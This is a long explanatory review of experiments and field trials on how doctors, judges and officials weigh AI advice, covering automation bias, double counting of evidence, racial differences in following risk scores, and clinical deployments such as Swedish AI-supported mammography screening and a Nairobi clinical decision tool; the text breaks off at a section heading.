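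People may also let an AI's errors through because checking is a nuisance rather than because they believe the AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when doing so took extra effort, and people with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A more accurate AI could make this problem worse. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, the operations researcher Gérard Cachon argues that as an AI improves, a careful check is less likely to find anything, and employers have to pay people more to do it.

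### Automation bias and anchoring in pathology

Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI's own mistakes instead of planting errors. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with the AI's figure on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

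To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted a case when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of the cutoff, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert then switched to the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. In another 29, the AI's estimate led an expert to switch from the wrong side to the correct one.

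When experts switched to the AI's side of the cutoff, they were wrong slightly more often than right. Yet experts' estimates became more accurate overall, with the average error falling from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both are possible because an estimate can cross to the wrong side of the cutoff while moving closer to the truth, as it would if the true figure were 27% and an expert moved from 45% to 24%.

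The 7% figure could be too low or too high as a measure of the AI's influence. It is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among the cases where the AI could have led an expert away from a correct answer. But people who look at an image twice often give two different estimates, and no group did the second round without AI, so some of the 38 experts' changes of mind would probably have happened anyway.

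Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression to measure anchoring, which can occur whether or not the final estimate is wrong:

final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × expert's first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

If the AI's estimate had been 10 points higher, the expert's final answer would have been about 4.4 points higher. The researchers call this anchoring bias, but a weight of 0.44 is about what an equally good colleague would deserve. The AI still influenced experts, though less, when its estimate was worse than their own. This is better evidence of bias, but only if the experts had some way of telling which estimates were bad. The regression may also overstate the AI's influence. An expert who looks at an image again may notice cells that they missed the first time and the AI had counted, and the regression will attribute the change to the AI.

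The countdown led experts to give the AI's estimate slightly more weight (0.48, up from 0.41) and their own slightly less (0.50, down from 0.57). The number of wrong switches was the same, 19, with or without it. Wrong switches made under the countdown were further from the truth, averaging 27.8 points off instead of 19.4, but with so few cases and so much variation among them, that difference could easily be chance.

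More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it), those with over 15 years of experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with under five. Relying on it less protects them from the AI's bad estimates, but they lose some of the benefit of its good ones. Experts who were confident in an AI-assisted answer had usually moved closer to the AI's estimate, but it isn't clear which came first, since agreeing with the AI could make people confident.

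### A better AI that did not help radiologists

The strongest evidence for too little weight comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which they revised in November 2025. They had 227 professional radiologists diagnose old cases from Stanford's hospital. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray, and the researchers varied two other things:

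| | Without AI prediction | With AI prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Without clinical history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI |
| With clinical history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI |

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone. The clinical history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can distinguish between conditions that look alike on an X-ray. For instance, a cloudy patch in the lung is probably pus if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely without one.

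This two-by-two design measures how much the AI and the history each help a radiologist, and whether having one changes how much the other helps. Some radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI, so the researchers could measure how much each person's estimate changed. One group of 33 radiologists in Vietnam read every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient.

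Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used a panel of five chest specialists as the standard. A condition counted as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, which could itself be wrong. The main results held when the researchers left out the cases on which the panel was unsure.

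By this standard, CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best possible combination of a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

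The average effect combines gains and losses. The AI helped when it put the probability of disease near zero, and did harm when it put the probability somewhere in the middle. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

The losses are more puzzling than the lack of an average gain. People who understand how reliable a piece of information is should never do worse on average for having it, because they can ignore it if it is useless. Giving the AI too little weight would explain why radiologists gained less than they could have, but not why they sometimes did worse than they would have without it.

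### Counting the same evidence twice

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of how people combine evidence. It works with odds instead of probabilities. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, because the condition is four times as likely to be present as absent. In the model,

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from one's own information)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. A perfect reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and works out the likelihood ratio *given what they already know*. Someone who gives the AI's evidence more weight than their own (b above d) shows automation bias, and someone who gives it less (b below d) shows automation neglect.

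Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds, sees a shadow on an X-ray and concludes that the chance of disease is 80%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is also 80%. If neither has any other evidence, the AI has added no information. Its likelihood ratio, given what the radiologist already knows, is 1, so the right answer is still 80%.

But a radiologist who treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 4 a second time, giving odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. Agarwal and colleagues call this double counting "signal dependence neglect."

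The best-fitting version of the model had radiologists making both mistakes. They treated overlapping evidence as independent, and they gave the AI's evidence much less weight (b = 0.26) than their own (d = 0.87). The two mistakes partly offset each other, so with those weights the radiologist in the example would report about 83%, only slightly too high. If the AI's 80% had come from separate evidence, the right answer would have been 94%, and the same radiologist would have been much too cautious.

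Double counting can also push someone in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist looks at an X-ray and thinks the chance is 50%, and the AI says 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, it looks like evidence for the condition, and a radiologist who counts it as separate evidence, with b = 0.26, will go up to about 59%. But the AI's lower estimate is based on the same X-ray, so if the AI is good at reading X-rays, the radiologist should probably come down. This fits the experiment, in which radiologists who saw an AI probability between 20% and 60% tended to raise their estimates, although the best use of the evidence would have been to lower them.

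Neglect alone couldn't have caused these losses. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who underweight the AI's evidence but give their own the right weight never do worse on average with the AI than without it, because they adjust their judgment in the right direction but not far enough. Automation bias can do harm by making people adjust too far, and double counting can make them adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

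The researchers then grouped the readings by how double counting would change a radiologist's estimate, and checked how the AI had actually affected the error in each group.

| How double counting moves the estimate | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| In the right direction, but perhaps too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
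| In the wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

The gains and losses cancel almost exactly when weighted by their shares, so the AI had almost no effect on the average despite its big effect on individual readings.

This is good evidence, but the exact weights depend on the model. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis, and b ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the three versions they compared. Because b was far below d in all three, the conclusion that radiologists underweighted the AI doesn't depend on the exact figure. The radiologists made these mistakes after seeing 50 examples of the AI's output and being told that it used only the X-ray. But they had little chance to learn from experience, because nobody told them afterwards which readings they had got right.

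### Dividing the cases instead

If showing a radiologist the AI's prediction helps in some cases and harms in others, a hospital could show it only where it helps. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best policy for one condition, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung). The AI's probability estimate would determine whether a case went to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. To choose the policy, they weighed mistakes against the cost of a radiologist's time, about $10 a patient.

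If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly everything. If it costs a great deal more, radiologists should handle about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The researchers conclude that radiologists and the AI should mostly divide the cases instead of working on them together. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, giving them the prediction would be best in most cases where a mistake is expensive.

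Nobody tried this policy on real patients. It deals with one condition at a time, and depends on radiologists behaving the same way when they know that the AI has already taken the easy cases. Agarwal and colleagues also say that it may not apply to generative AI, such as chatbots. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued for separate roles more generally. He said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

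Another way to avoid double counting is to give the AI different evidence. Alex Moehring, also one of the researchers, told Wharton Human AI Research that a slightly weaker AI could help people more if developers trained it on information the person doesn't already have. A hospital that chose its AI by accuracy alone would reject such a system.

### The same accuracy under two labels

Radiologists may have underweighted CheXpert because they doubted its accuracy, or because it was an AI. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) separated these explanations by holding accuracy constant. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians six written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated again. For about half, the result came from a hypothetical AI tool, and for the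 rest, from a dipstick, the cheap urine test they use all the time.

Both had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, meaning that they caught 80% of infections and correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% ÷ 40%), and a negative result is a third as likely (20% ÷ 60%). For a physician who starts at 50%, the right answer is 67% after a positive result and 25% after a negative one. The weights that the researchers estimated imply these answers:

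| Starting from 50% | Correct answer | With a dipstick | With the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| After a negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. With the AI, they changed their estimates by 41% less on average. Much of that difference came from the about 34% of physicians who moved their estimates by less than three points in most of their AI cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group. The others responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but they too underused the negative AI result, the more informative of the two.

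The reason is probably training, since medical schools teach that this kind of dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than confirming one, and nobody had taught these physicians a similar rule for the AI. The mistake could affect patients, because physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

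The two results may not be equivalent. The physicians learned that the AI used the patient's medical history, some of which they had already read in the written case. If they had taken that history into account in their first estimate, they had already used part of the AI's evidence and were right to adjust less. The dipstick result did not repeat information from the case. The overlap could explain some caution, but it is a poor explanation for why a third of the physicians barely changed their estimates.

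The second half of the experiment also suggests that the physicians weren't thinking about overlap. They now saw an AI result and a dipstick result together. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already used the dipstick, and told others that it had not. The first group should have moved less, because the dipstick added no new information, but the difference between the groups was only 0.2 points. In similar low-risk cases, a redundant positive dipstick nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions, from a low starting point. So the Danish physicians double counted just as the radiologists did, even when told that the evidence overlapped.

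The physicians who ignored the AI don't seem to have been worse doctors. Prescribing records showed no clear difference between them and the rest, although their clinics made less use of technology such as video consultations. When the researchers asked for reasons, the non-users tended to express general distrust or say they couldn't see how the tool worked. None of the physicians mentioned legal liability, perhaps because doctors in Denmark have little reason to fear being sued. This was their first encounter with an invented tool, and some caution about a new product is reasonable. Their distrust might fade or grow over a few months, depending on the tool's results.

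### Doctors with a chatbot

People often cite an older trial as proof that doctors fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases at the end of 2023. Half could use a chatbot as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

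This looks like automation neglect, but the headline result doesn't show whether it is. Physicians may have rejected good answers, or they may have asked questions too narrow to get them. Only the first would mean they gave the advice too little weight. The chatbot, GPT-4, is now several generations old, and few physicians had much practice with such tools in 2023. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of the same model found a modest improvement. It also cites recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have had some training in AI.

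### Why experiments find both mistakes

A doctor who sides with the AI in a random half of their disagreements can look gullible in one experiment and stubborn in another without behaving any differently. If researchers have planted an error in the AI's advice in every case of disagreement, the doctor follows wrong advice in half of those cases. If the AI is right in every disagreement, the doctor rejects good advice half of the time.

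Much of the apparent conflict in this research comes from how the experiments were designed. Qazi and colleagues made half of the AI's suggestions wrong in one group, so they were bound to learn more about misplaced trust than about misplaced doubt. Agarwal and colleagues used an AI that outperformed most of their participants, so they had more opportunity to find people giving its advice too little weight. A hospital can't learn from either experiment which mistake its own doctors will make more often, because that depends on how often its AI is wrong and whether the doctors can recognize its errors. Even a doctor who gives a reliable AI's advice exactly the right weight will sometimes follow it when it is wrong.

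Professionals can give AI advice both too much weight and too little within one experiment, so differences in study design don't fully explain the conflict. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians judged the output of two systems, an agent that used tools and showed its steps and a model that reasoned without tools. They trusted wrong outputs at similar rates, 23.9% for the agent and 27.4% for the other model. They distrusted correct outputs 4.6% of the time for the agent and 52.9% for the other model, although these two figures rest on only 5 and 37 cases. Seeing the agent's steps may have reassured physicians about correct answers without doing much to help them spot wrong ones.

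Explanations do not reliably prevent over-reliance on AI. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate, and standard explanations did not prevent this. It also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that an explanation helps when it makes checking the AI's answer easier than blindly accepting it. This fits the finding that people correct fewer errors when doing so takes effort.

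The evidence only partly supports the idea that novices trust AI too much and experts too little. Experience reduced reliance on AI in the pathology experiment. In the mammography experiment, it reduced the damage from wrong suggestions, but the damage was still large among the most experienced radiologists. A later analysis of the X-ray experiment, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted who would benefit from the AI. Seniority is therefore probably a poor basis for deciding which doctors in a hospital should get the AI.

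It makes more sense to warn professionals about the particular suggestions that deserve suspicion. The group behind the Pakistani trial tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each suggestion. The researchers based the ratings and traffic lights on the average of three other language models. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

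The result is encouraging, but planted errors are an easy test for a traffic light. The researchers wrote the mistakes themselves, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Models may be more likely to share real mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text. If ChatGPT and the three models all made the same mistake, the light would be green, and a doctor who took it for independent confirmation would be double counting again.

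## Do people follow AI advice evenly across groups?

The experiments with doctors measured how much weight people give advice on average, but officials can follow the same advice more often for one group than for another. Suppose a model recommends a fraud investigation for 40% of the people in group A and 40% of those in group B. Officials act on the recommendation 80% of the time for group A and 50% of the time for group B, and never investigate anyone without one. Then

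share investigated = share recommended for investigation × share of those recommendations followed

so officials investigate 32% of group A and 20% of group B. An auditor who checked only the model would find that it treats the groups identically.

The 12-point gap doesn't prove that the advice amplified bias. If officials investigated 40% of group A and 20% of group B before they had the model, the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12. The gap doesn't prove prejudice either, because officials may have information about group B that the model lacks, such as an innocent reason for missing paperwork.

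People may follow AI advice more often for one group than for another because of selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it fits their stereotypes or prior beliefs. But this gap can also appear because people double count facts the model has already used, or because the officials who handle most of one group's cases pay less attention to advice in all their cases. These causes need different remedies, and the evidence for selective adherence itself is quite limited.

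### Three experiments in the Netherlands

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence in three survey experiments. Participants made a personnel decision about teachers, using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts.

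The first experiment, with 605 Dutch citizens, tested for automation bias. Participants were no more likely to stick to the prediction despite the contrary evidence when an algorithm made it than when an expert did, so the experiment found no sign that people defer to machines in particular. But this only tests whether people trust algorithms more than experts. Participants who trusted both far too much would have produced the same result.

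The second experiment, with 904 citizens, again found no automation bias. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to go along with a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect did not differ significantly between algorithmic and expert advice.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to the people who would use such advice at work. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran this experiment shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

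That is plausible, but the second and third experiments differed in their participants as well as their timing. Civil servants may have been more even-handed than other citizens all along, because of their training or their experience of applying rules. They may also have guessed what the survey was about and given the answers they thought they should. The scandal would have made guessing easier, so it could have changed their answers without changing how they treat people at work.

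The results of the two experiments may also differ by chance. In a simple version of the design, half of the participants would judge a minority teacher, half would judge a majority teacher, and about half of each group would follow the advice. The difference between the groups would then have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points with 904 participants and about 5.3 with 1,345. If the first experiment found a gap of 8 points and the second a gap of 2, researchers would report an effect only in the first. But the 6-point difference between those gaps would have a margin of error of 8.4 points, so it would not be good evidence that the two populations differ.

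A better test of the awareness explanation would survey citizens and civil servants at the same time and remind a random half of each group about the scandal. If awareness suppresses selective adherence, the people reminded should show less of it.

### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, tested whether people respond unevenly to a risk score. They asked 554 Americans recruited online to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Each participant read 25 short profiles, which included the defendant's race and gender, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some also saw a score based on the defendant's age, type of offence and record, but not race or gender. The defendants were real people whom courts had released, so the researchers knew whether they had missed court or been arrested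 again.

Both groups of participants judged the same 500 defendants, so Green and Chen could use the average estimates with and without the score to calculate a weight of advice for each defendant, which they call the score's influence. When the score was lower than people's unaided estimates, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 for one race and 0.60 for the other). When the score was higher, participants followed it more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

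The difference in influence had only a small practical effect. If people would estimate a risk of 30% unaided and the score is 40%, an influence of 0.68 gives 36.8% and an influence of 0.54 gives 35.4%. In the experiment, higher scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). It was significant when each participant's prediction was treated separately, but predictions about the same defendant aren't independent, so that test may overstate the certainty of the result. The uneven influence also appeared only where the score was about 10 points above the unaided estimate. The researchers had predicted this response to high scores in advance, which supports the finding, but they had also predicted that low scores would help white defendants more, which didn't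 happen.

Green and Chen also checked how often participants who saw the score departed from it:

| Participant's estimate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Above the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Below the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants went above the score more often for Black defendants, but race had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for other facts about the defendant and the case. Participants went above the score for people who were younger, had longer records, had missed court before or faced a violent charge. The score already included those facts. A participant who saw a score of 40%, noticed a long list of arrests and went up to 50% was counting the arrests twice. Black defendants in the data had longer records on average, so double counting raised the estimates for them more often, even without any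 stereotype about race.

Employers and courts may not be able to fix double counting by telling people what the score includes. The Danish physicians double counted a urine test even after researchers told them that the AI had used it. Judges may also react to facts that predict little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, judges whose overrides did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although this was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

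Stereotypes may still have had some effect, since race helped explain the influence of high scores even after the researchers accounted for criminal record. But the score also made participants' predictions more accurate and lowered their false positive rate for both groups. It closed about 59% of the gap between participants' unaided accuracy and the score's own accuracy for Black defendants, and about 60% for white defendants. People can therefore follow advice unevenly and still treat both groups better than they would have without it.

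The participants were members of the public, most of them white, who read brief profiles instead of meeting defendants. They were also poor at noticing unfairness. Their ratings of the score's fairness were not significantly related to the gap between its false positive rates for the Black and white defendants they had seen. Institutions may therefore be unable to rely on their staff to notice when a tool is unfair.

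### Uneven overrides in Kentucky

Kentucky judges began to receive recommendations for lenient bail in 2011. The Intercept (2020) reported an early finding from Albright's research that judges overrode these recommendations more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for white defendants at the same risk level.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that judges heard the risk level but not the score. A defendant whose only risk factor was a pending case scored 7 points, while one who also had misdemeanour convictions, a missed court date and a history of drug abuse scored 13. Both were labelled "moderate", so a judge could interpret the label as nearly low for one defendant and nearly high for another.

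In a 2024 version of her paper on the reform, Albright estimated the effect separately by race, taking account of the exact score. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, 31.2% of white defendants and 29.8% of Black defendants got lenient bail. This 1.4-point gap grew to 9.3 points afterwards. If judges had followed every recommendation, the gap would still have grown, but only to 3.3 points, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Most of the increase in the gap therefore came from judges' discretion.

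Most of the racial difference in the law's effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone, not because individual judges gave its benefit to white defendants and withheld it from Black defendants. When Albright accounted for differences in how judges responded to the law overall, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

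A racial gap can arise even if no judge considers race. Suppose one judge follows lenient recommendations 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, regardless of race. The first judge handles 900 white and 50 Black defendants, while the second handles 100 white and 50 Black defendants. Across the two courts, 57% of white defendants and 45% of Black defendants benefit from the recommendation.

This pattern widens the racial gap compared with the same courts without advice, but it isn't selective adherence, because neither judge follows the advice more readily for one race. Training judges to recognise their own stereotypes would do little to narrow the gap. The state would have to find out why some courts ignore the recommendation.

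Albright suggests that judges in racially mixed places expect the recommendation to give them less protection from criticism. In her data, judges whose caseloads had a Black share 10 percentage points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation. But this relationship lost statistical significance when she accounted for whether the county was rural, so something else about city courts may explain it. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the reform, which Albright cites, also found that judges with more white defendants became more lenient. It found no remaining change in racial disparities after accounting for differences in how courts responded.

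There is another reason to be cautious about the race results. The 2025 version of Albright's paper omits them from its abstract and outline and focuses on the average effect of the recommendation. They may still be right, but they are less settled than her main finding.

### Studies that find no difference

Other evidence suggests little or no difference between groups. In Dane County, showing judges the Public Safety Assessment did not have a significantly different effect on errors for white and non-white defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a systematic review of 21 articles by Lawson and colleagues, which found little evidence that risk tools affect racial or ethnic groups differently. However, Lawson and colleagues said few of the studies were high quality.

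Judges in Virginia departed from the state's score in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants. In one hiring experiment, evaluators were more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his.

The null results from courts don't rule out selective adherence. A trial of fewer than 2,000 cases could not detect a racial difference of one or two points, about the size Green and Chen found. Studies of a tool's overall impact also combine several effects that can partly cancel out, including differences in the scores, between courts and in how each judge treats each group.

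Direct replications of the Dutch design seem to be scarce, but a more recent CV-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues tested the same idea. Participants followed advice that favoured white candidates about as readily as advice that favoured non-white ones. If they had stereotypes about who belongs in well-paid jobs, they should have followed the advice favouring white candidates more readily.

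That study found no selective adherence where one might expect it, but its participants had shown no significant racial preference without advice, so they may not have had strong stereotypes to act on. They also had little reason to reject the advice, whereas the Dutch participants had evidence that contradicted the prediction and had to decide which to believe. Stereotypes may matter more when people have to choose between conflicting evidence.

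### Ordinary stereotyping or a problem with algorithms?

Selective adherence could be a new problem that algorithms create. A prejudiced official might hesitate to act on a colleague's opinion of a minority teacher but feel justified in acting on a score that seems objective. Selective adherence could also be ordinary stereotyping, in which people accept any evidence that confirms what they already believe, whether from an algorithm, a colleague or a newspaper.

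The evidence leans towards ordinary stereotyping. In the second Dutch experiment, people followed unfavourable predictions selectively whether the predictions came from experts or an algorithm. Green and Chen cite research showing that people's existing attitudes to the police affected how they interpreted body-camera footage. They also cite evidence from Florida that white judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than they gave white defendants with the same crime and the same score under the state's sentencing formula.

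But the Dutch result is too imprecise to show whether selective adherence is stronger with algorithms than with experts. Testing this requires comparing two gaps in adherence, one for each source of advice. If the 904 participants were split evenly among the four combinations of teacher and source, the comparison has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the study could miss a fairly large difference.

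A comparison of two kinds of advice also can't show what people would have done without any. Someone who was going to decide against the minority teacher anyway will appear to follow a low rating. The design needs a group that gets no advice, as in this table of invented results:

| Share who decide against the teacher | Minority teacher | Majority teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
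| Low rating from an expert | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Low rating from an algorithm | 65% | 45% | 20 points |

Here, participants agree with the expert's low rating more often for the minority teacher, but the rating raises the rate of decisions against each teacher by 20 points. The 10-point gap between the teachers is prejudice that existed without the advice. The algorithm's rating adds 30 points for the minority teacher and 20 for the other, so people follow the algorithm's advice selectively. If the gap were also 20 points with the expert's rating, selective adherence would be real but not specific to algorithms.

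The experiment should also include high ratings, because officials can be selective by rejecting favourable advice about a minority. Researchers would need roughly 800 people in each of the six groups in the table, or about 4,800 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the expert's gap and the algorithm's, before adding any high ratings. Green and Chen's experiment had a group without advice but no human adviser, so its results could not show whether people were responding to algorithms in particular or to advice in general.

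Whether people are as selective with AI advice as with human advice matters most to an institution that is replacing one with the other. If they are equally selective with both, replacing a colleague's opinion with an algorithm's won't make this bias worse, and could reduce bias overall if the algorithm is fairer. An institution that is adding advice where there was none needs to know whether the advice widens the gap between groups, and it matters little whether an expert's advice would do the same.

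When a decision doesn't require meeting the person, the institution can also hide group membership from the official. In the hiring experiment with web developers, the gender gap disappeared when evaluators couldn't see names. Hiding group membership is harder in a courtroom, where the judge can see the defendant, and it doesn't stop people from double counting a criminal record.

An institution can look for these problems in its own records if it logs every recommendation and override. It should compare override rates by group separately for harsh and lenient recommendations, because differences between groups can cancel out in a combined rate. It should then repeat the comparison within each official's cases to find out whether individuals treat groups differently or some offices ignore the advice. Requiring equal override rates across groups could do harm, though, if the model is biased.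 Child protection staff in one American agency seem to have narrowed a racial gap by departing from their algorithm's scores.

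## Do the results hold in working clinics and child protection offices?

Doctors in a working clinic are responsible for what happens to the patient and can ask another question or order another test, so they may treat advice more carefully than doctors in an experiment do. But they are also busy and use the same system for months, so they may stop checking its answers or start clicking past its warnings.

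Several large studies have now examined AI advisers in daily use. Most found that decisions improved by some measure. The evidence that patients and families benefited is weaker, and few of the studies provide much evidence about bias.

### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The largest study is MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram first. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, low- and intermediate-risk mammograms then went to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and the software also gave the radiologists decision support. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself.

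The trial randomised 105,934 women. Screening with the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper. Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, and false positives did not rise significantly.

Finding more cancers is only useful if some of them would have done harm. The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was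 no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the 18% upper limit is just within that threshold.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, which was statistically significant. It depends on both of the earlier figures:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With the AI, screening found 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, of the cancers. Most of the improvement came from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 that screening found, because interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Taken at face value, the other 1.2 would not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some could be slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph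 nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle this, because the women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find if the AI mostly found them earlier.

The gain in sensitivity was similar across age groups and levels of breast density. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose cancers are hardest to see on a mammogram, sensitivity rose from 60% to 71.1% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The AI seems to have narrowed the gap in sensitivity between these women and the average from about 14 percentage points to about 9. But the trial had fewer than 800 cancers, and only some were in these women, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

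MASAI is good evidence that the automation bias seen in experiments need not outweigh the benefits of advice in practice. Planted errors badly misled radiologists in the mammography experiment, but in both MASAI groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the advice, because the AI also determined which mammograms got a second reader.

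### A safety net for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem and a yellow bell, which clinicians can ignore, for moderate concerns. A red alert pops up for serious concerns, and clinicians must acknowledge it but can then carry on with their original plan.

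*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult, and treatment errors were 13% less common. The reported figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

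The raters saw only the notes, not the patients, and AI Consult also changed how clinicians wrote. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Some of the apparent improvement in care could therefore be better record-keeping. The raters also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

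Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their opinions may also be a poor guide to the quality of care, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%).

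### Getting clinicians to use it

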